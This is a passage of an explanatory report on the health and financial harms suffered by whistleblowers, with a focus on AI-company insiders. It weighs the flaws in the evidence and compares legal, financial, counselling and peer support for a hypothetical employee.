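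In the Dutch study, 22 of the 27 reported a very bad effect on their income, and none reported a good one. In Lennane's study, only ten of the 35 had a full-time job, and 17 had considered suicide. Thirty were parents, and they said that 60 of their 77 children had been badly affected.

The careers of technology whistleblowers have varied more. Of the six people in AIWI's named cases, three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company that he or she warned about. Lukasz Krupski won both of his cases against Tesla but still could not find work when AIWI published his story. Skills may partly explain the difference, since an AI researcher can usually find an employer or a donor more easily than Krupski, who prepared cars for customers. But these six people became well known, so their careers are a poor guide to what would happen to a junior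 tester.

### Why the figures may be too high

All three studies found their subjects through organisations that help whistleblowers. Lennane's subjects contacted a support group after a publicity campaign, and Rothschild's had called an advice line mentioned in a magazine. Van der Velden and colleagues recruited through a Dutch expert group and a government advice service. People whose employer thanked them and fixed the problem have little reason to contact such organisations.

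This could greatly distort the results. Suppose that 20 out of 100 whistleblowers develop severe problems. If half of those 20 ask a support group for help, and one in eight of the other 80 does, the group will have ten members with severe problems and ten without. A researcher who surveyed them would find a rate of 50%, when the true rate was 20%. There may also be some bias in the other direction, because people who are very unwell may not feel able to fill in a questionnaire.

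None of the studies measured anyone's health before the disclosure. Van der Velden and colleagues argue that more than 80% of their group are very unlikely to have been ill already. This is reasonable, but some may have been, and a long conflict at work can make a person ill before she reports anything. The studies also can't separate the effect of speaking out from the effects of retaliation or of witnessing the wrongdoing. Rothschild and Miethe's 218 silent observers, who saw wrongdoing but didn't report it, could help separate these effects, but Rothschild gave Joshi no health figures for them.

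Newer research has not filled these gaps. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) found 34 studies of what follows a disclosure, 26 of which included Americans. Most such studies question people only once instead of following them over time. The review covered only journals on a list used by business schools, so it may have missed medical research. It notes that Norwegian workplaces, where managers and staff are on more equal terms, are said to treat whistleblowers better. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare* (Nanthakumaran, Orjiakor and Balabanova, 2026) reviewed 25 sources on corruption and mental health, only one of which examined retaliation after a disclosure.

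A better study would survey a whole workforce every year and wait for some employees to report concerns. If the roughly 15,000 people at frontier AI companies took part and 1% reported a serious concern in a given year, researchers could compare the health of those 150 people before and after they reported it, and with that of colleagues who had seen a problem but not reported it. The companies would have to let an outside body hold the answers, because few employees would tell their employer that they were depressed and hiding a safety concern.

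### What AI insiders describe

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of stress among whistleblowers at AI companies. The evidence consists of what a few people have chosen to say publicly, and people who are coping badly may prefer not to speak.

Jacob Coxon told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that deciding to leave was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". His description fits a long build-up of strain better than a reaction to one event, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

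Others have described the discomfort of staying or the difficulty of leaving. William Saunders said in a 2024 podcast interview that he had not wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI". Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote on X when he resigned that year that stepping away was one of the hardest things he had ever done, because the work was so urgent. Believing that the stakes are enormous can therefore make both staying and leaving painful. Leike had to choose between lending his name to a company whose priorities he disagreed with and giving up a position from which he might reduce the danger.

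*How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum for people in conflict with an AI company, gives the fullest account of fear. Its author says the leader of a frontier AI company made a veiled threat, warning that other people might do unpredictable things out of love for the company. The author describes living on savings with no income, while friends knew only vaguely about the stress. The author also says that large law firms refused the case because an executive had already consulted each of them, creating a conflict of interest.

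Nobody has independently confirmed this account, and the author names neither the company nor the executive. The author was raising money for security costs and for a new support organisation. The account is still useful evidence of how isolated such a person can feel, but some of its advice could make matters worse. The author tells readers that a lack of evidence should not reassure them and that waiting for proof can be dangerous, which would leave a frightened person with no way to find out that she was safe.

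Connor Leahy, whose group ControlAI lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that AI staff had long kept quiet because they were scared of seeming too alarmist. The investor Roy Bahat said that sober researchers were "now sounding terrified". Both men are outsiders who talk to people at AI companies, so their accounts of those people's feelings are secondhand, and Leahy has a political reason to stress them.

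Discussions of this subject often mention Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher. In October 2024 the New York Times published his view that the company had broken copyright law in training its models. He died the following month, aged 26. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and his family disputes that finding. His public objection was about copyright, not catastrophic risk. The timing of his objection does not show why he died.

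### How stress reduces the number of warnings

This strain is likely to be worst for the employees who care most about the danger, and who are therefore most likely to report it. Most of the departing safety staff Buck Shlegeris had talked to left partly because they found the work very unpleasant. If such people leave quietly, even fewer potential whistleblowers remain.

Suppose 20 people know of a danger. Five are very worried, and each has a 15% chance of reporting it. The other 15 each have a 2% chance. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 67%. Now suppose three of the worried five resign from exhaustion and the company replaces them with people like the other 15. Twenty people still know of the danger, but the chance of at least one report falls to 50%.

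A resignation can also be a warning, as Coxon's was, so how much is lost when people leave depends on whether they say anything specific on their way out. Someone who resigns because she is worn out may have little energy left for a public argument. Stress can also undermine the warnings people give. An employee who has barely slept for a week is more likely to send the wrong file to the wrong person, which would give her company a legitimate reason to dismiss her.

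Insiders who stay may keep quiet because of what they have heard happens to whistleblowers, and the research itself could add to their fear. An insider who reads that 84% of whistleblowers suffered severe depression or anxiety may decide that no report is worth the risk, without learning that the figure came from people who had called an advice line. Supporters of whistleblowers often quote such numbers to argue for better protection, which may frighten some of the people they want to protect.

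### Which kinds of support help

Van der Velden and colleagues knew of no randomised trial of any support for whistleblowers. The case for each kind of help therefore rests on indirect evidence and on how well that help deals with a known cause of stress.

Early legal advice can reduce Ruth's uncertainty. A small choice, such as telling METR before telling a regulator, can decide whether she has any legal protection, and a lawyer can help her make that choice only if she asks first. A lawyer must also keep what she says confidential, so talking to one may make her feel less isolated. AIWI knows that the whistleblower had legal support in three of its six named cases and thinks the true share is higher, but six cases can't show that people with lawyers fared better. Before giving a firm any details, Ruth should ask it to confirm in writing that it has no conflict of interest.

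There is good indirect evidence that financial support would help whistleblowers, because loss of income is among the most common harms in all three studies. Suppose that Ruth has $120,000 in savings and can't sell her shares. If she loses her job and spends $8,000 a month on living costs and $4,000 a month on a lawyer, her savings will last ten months. With a free lawyer, they would last 15 months. If her case took two years, she would be $72,000 short even with a free lawyer, so she would need a new job or a grant, or might have to accept a poor settlement. VoiceGuard calls for financial help from the state, and for courts to block retaliation before it happens, because legal victories often come after whistleblowers have already been harmed. EU law allows member states to offer whistleblowers financial and psychological support but does not require it.

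Counselling has the strongest evidence from outside this field. Many trials show that psychological therapy can relieve depression and anxiety, and there is no obvious reason it would fail for whistleblowers. It can't stop an employer from punishing someone, so it works best alongside legal and financial help. Only 11 of the 23 Dutch whistleblowers with severe symptoms had seen a mental health professional in the past year, while 22 of all 27 had visited their family doctor. Family doctors are well placed to notice the problem if they ask about work. Ruth would be wise to choose her own therapist instead of one her company provides, and she can talk about fear and sleeplessness without describing the model. Anyone who is thinking about suicide needs help from a doctor or a crisis line at once, whatever stage the case has reached.

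The evidence that contact with other whistleblowers helps is weaker. *The Health Consequences of Speaking Out* reports interviews with members of Whistleblowers Australia, who coped by telling their stories and seeking support from counsellors and others. Everyone interviewed had joined the group, so the interviews can't show how they would have managed without it. Contact should still ease the feeling of being the only one, and another whistleblower can say how long a regulator usually takes to reply. AIWI and Psst can help insiders find such people or the right professionals.

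AI employees have already found some of this companionship on their own. According to The Irish Times, some joked in September 2026 that they had lost count of their private group chats about AI safety. Unlike a support group for retired civil servants, these chats carry the risk that a leak investigator may ask to read them. Members can reduce the risk by discussing how they are coping and leaving out technical details. Friends with no connection to AI are safer to talk to and may be better at getting Ruth to think about something else.

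With ten days left, Ruth should see a lawyer first, because legal mistakes are the hardest to undo. She could also spend an evening working out how many months her savings would last, so that she has a number instead of a vague fear.

Support organisations could find out what works without spending much more. A fund with money for only half of its applicants could choose them by lottery and offer the rest its usual advice. It could ask both groups the Dutch researchers' five questions at the start and again six months later. If 200 people took part and severe problems fell to 25% among those who got money but stayed at 45% among the others, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The fund would also know, for the first time, how ill its applicants had been before it helped them.
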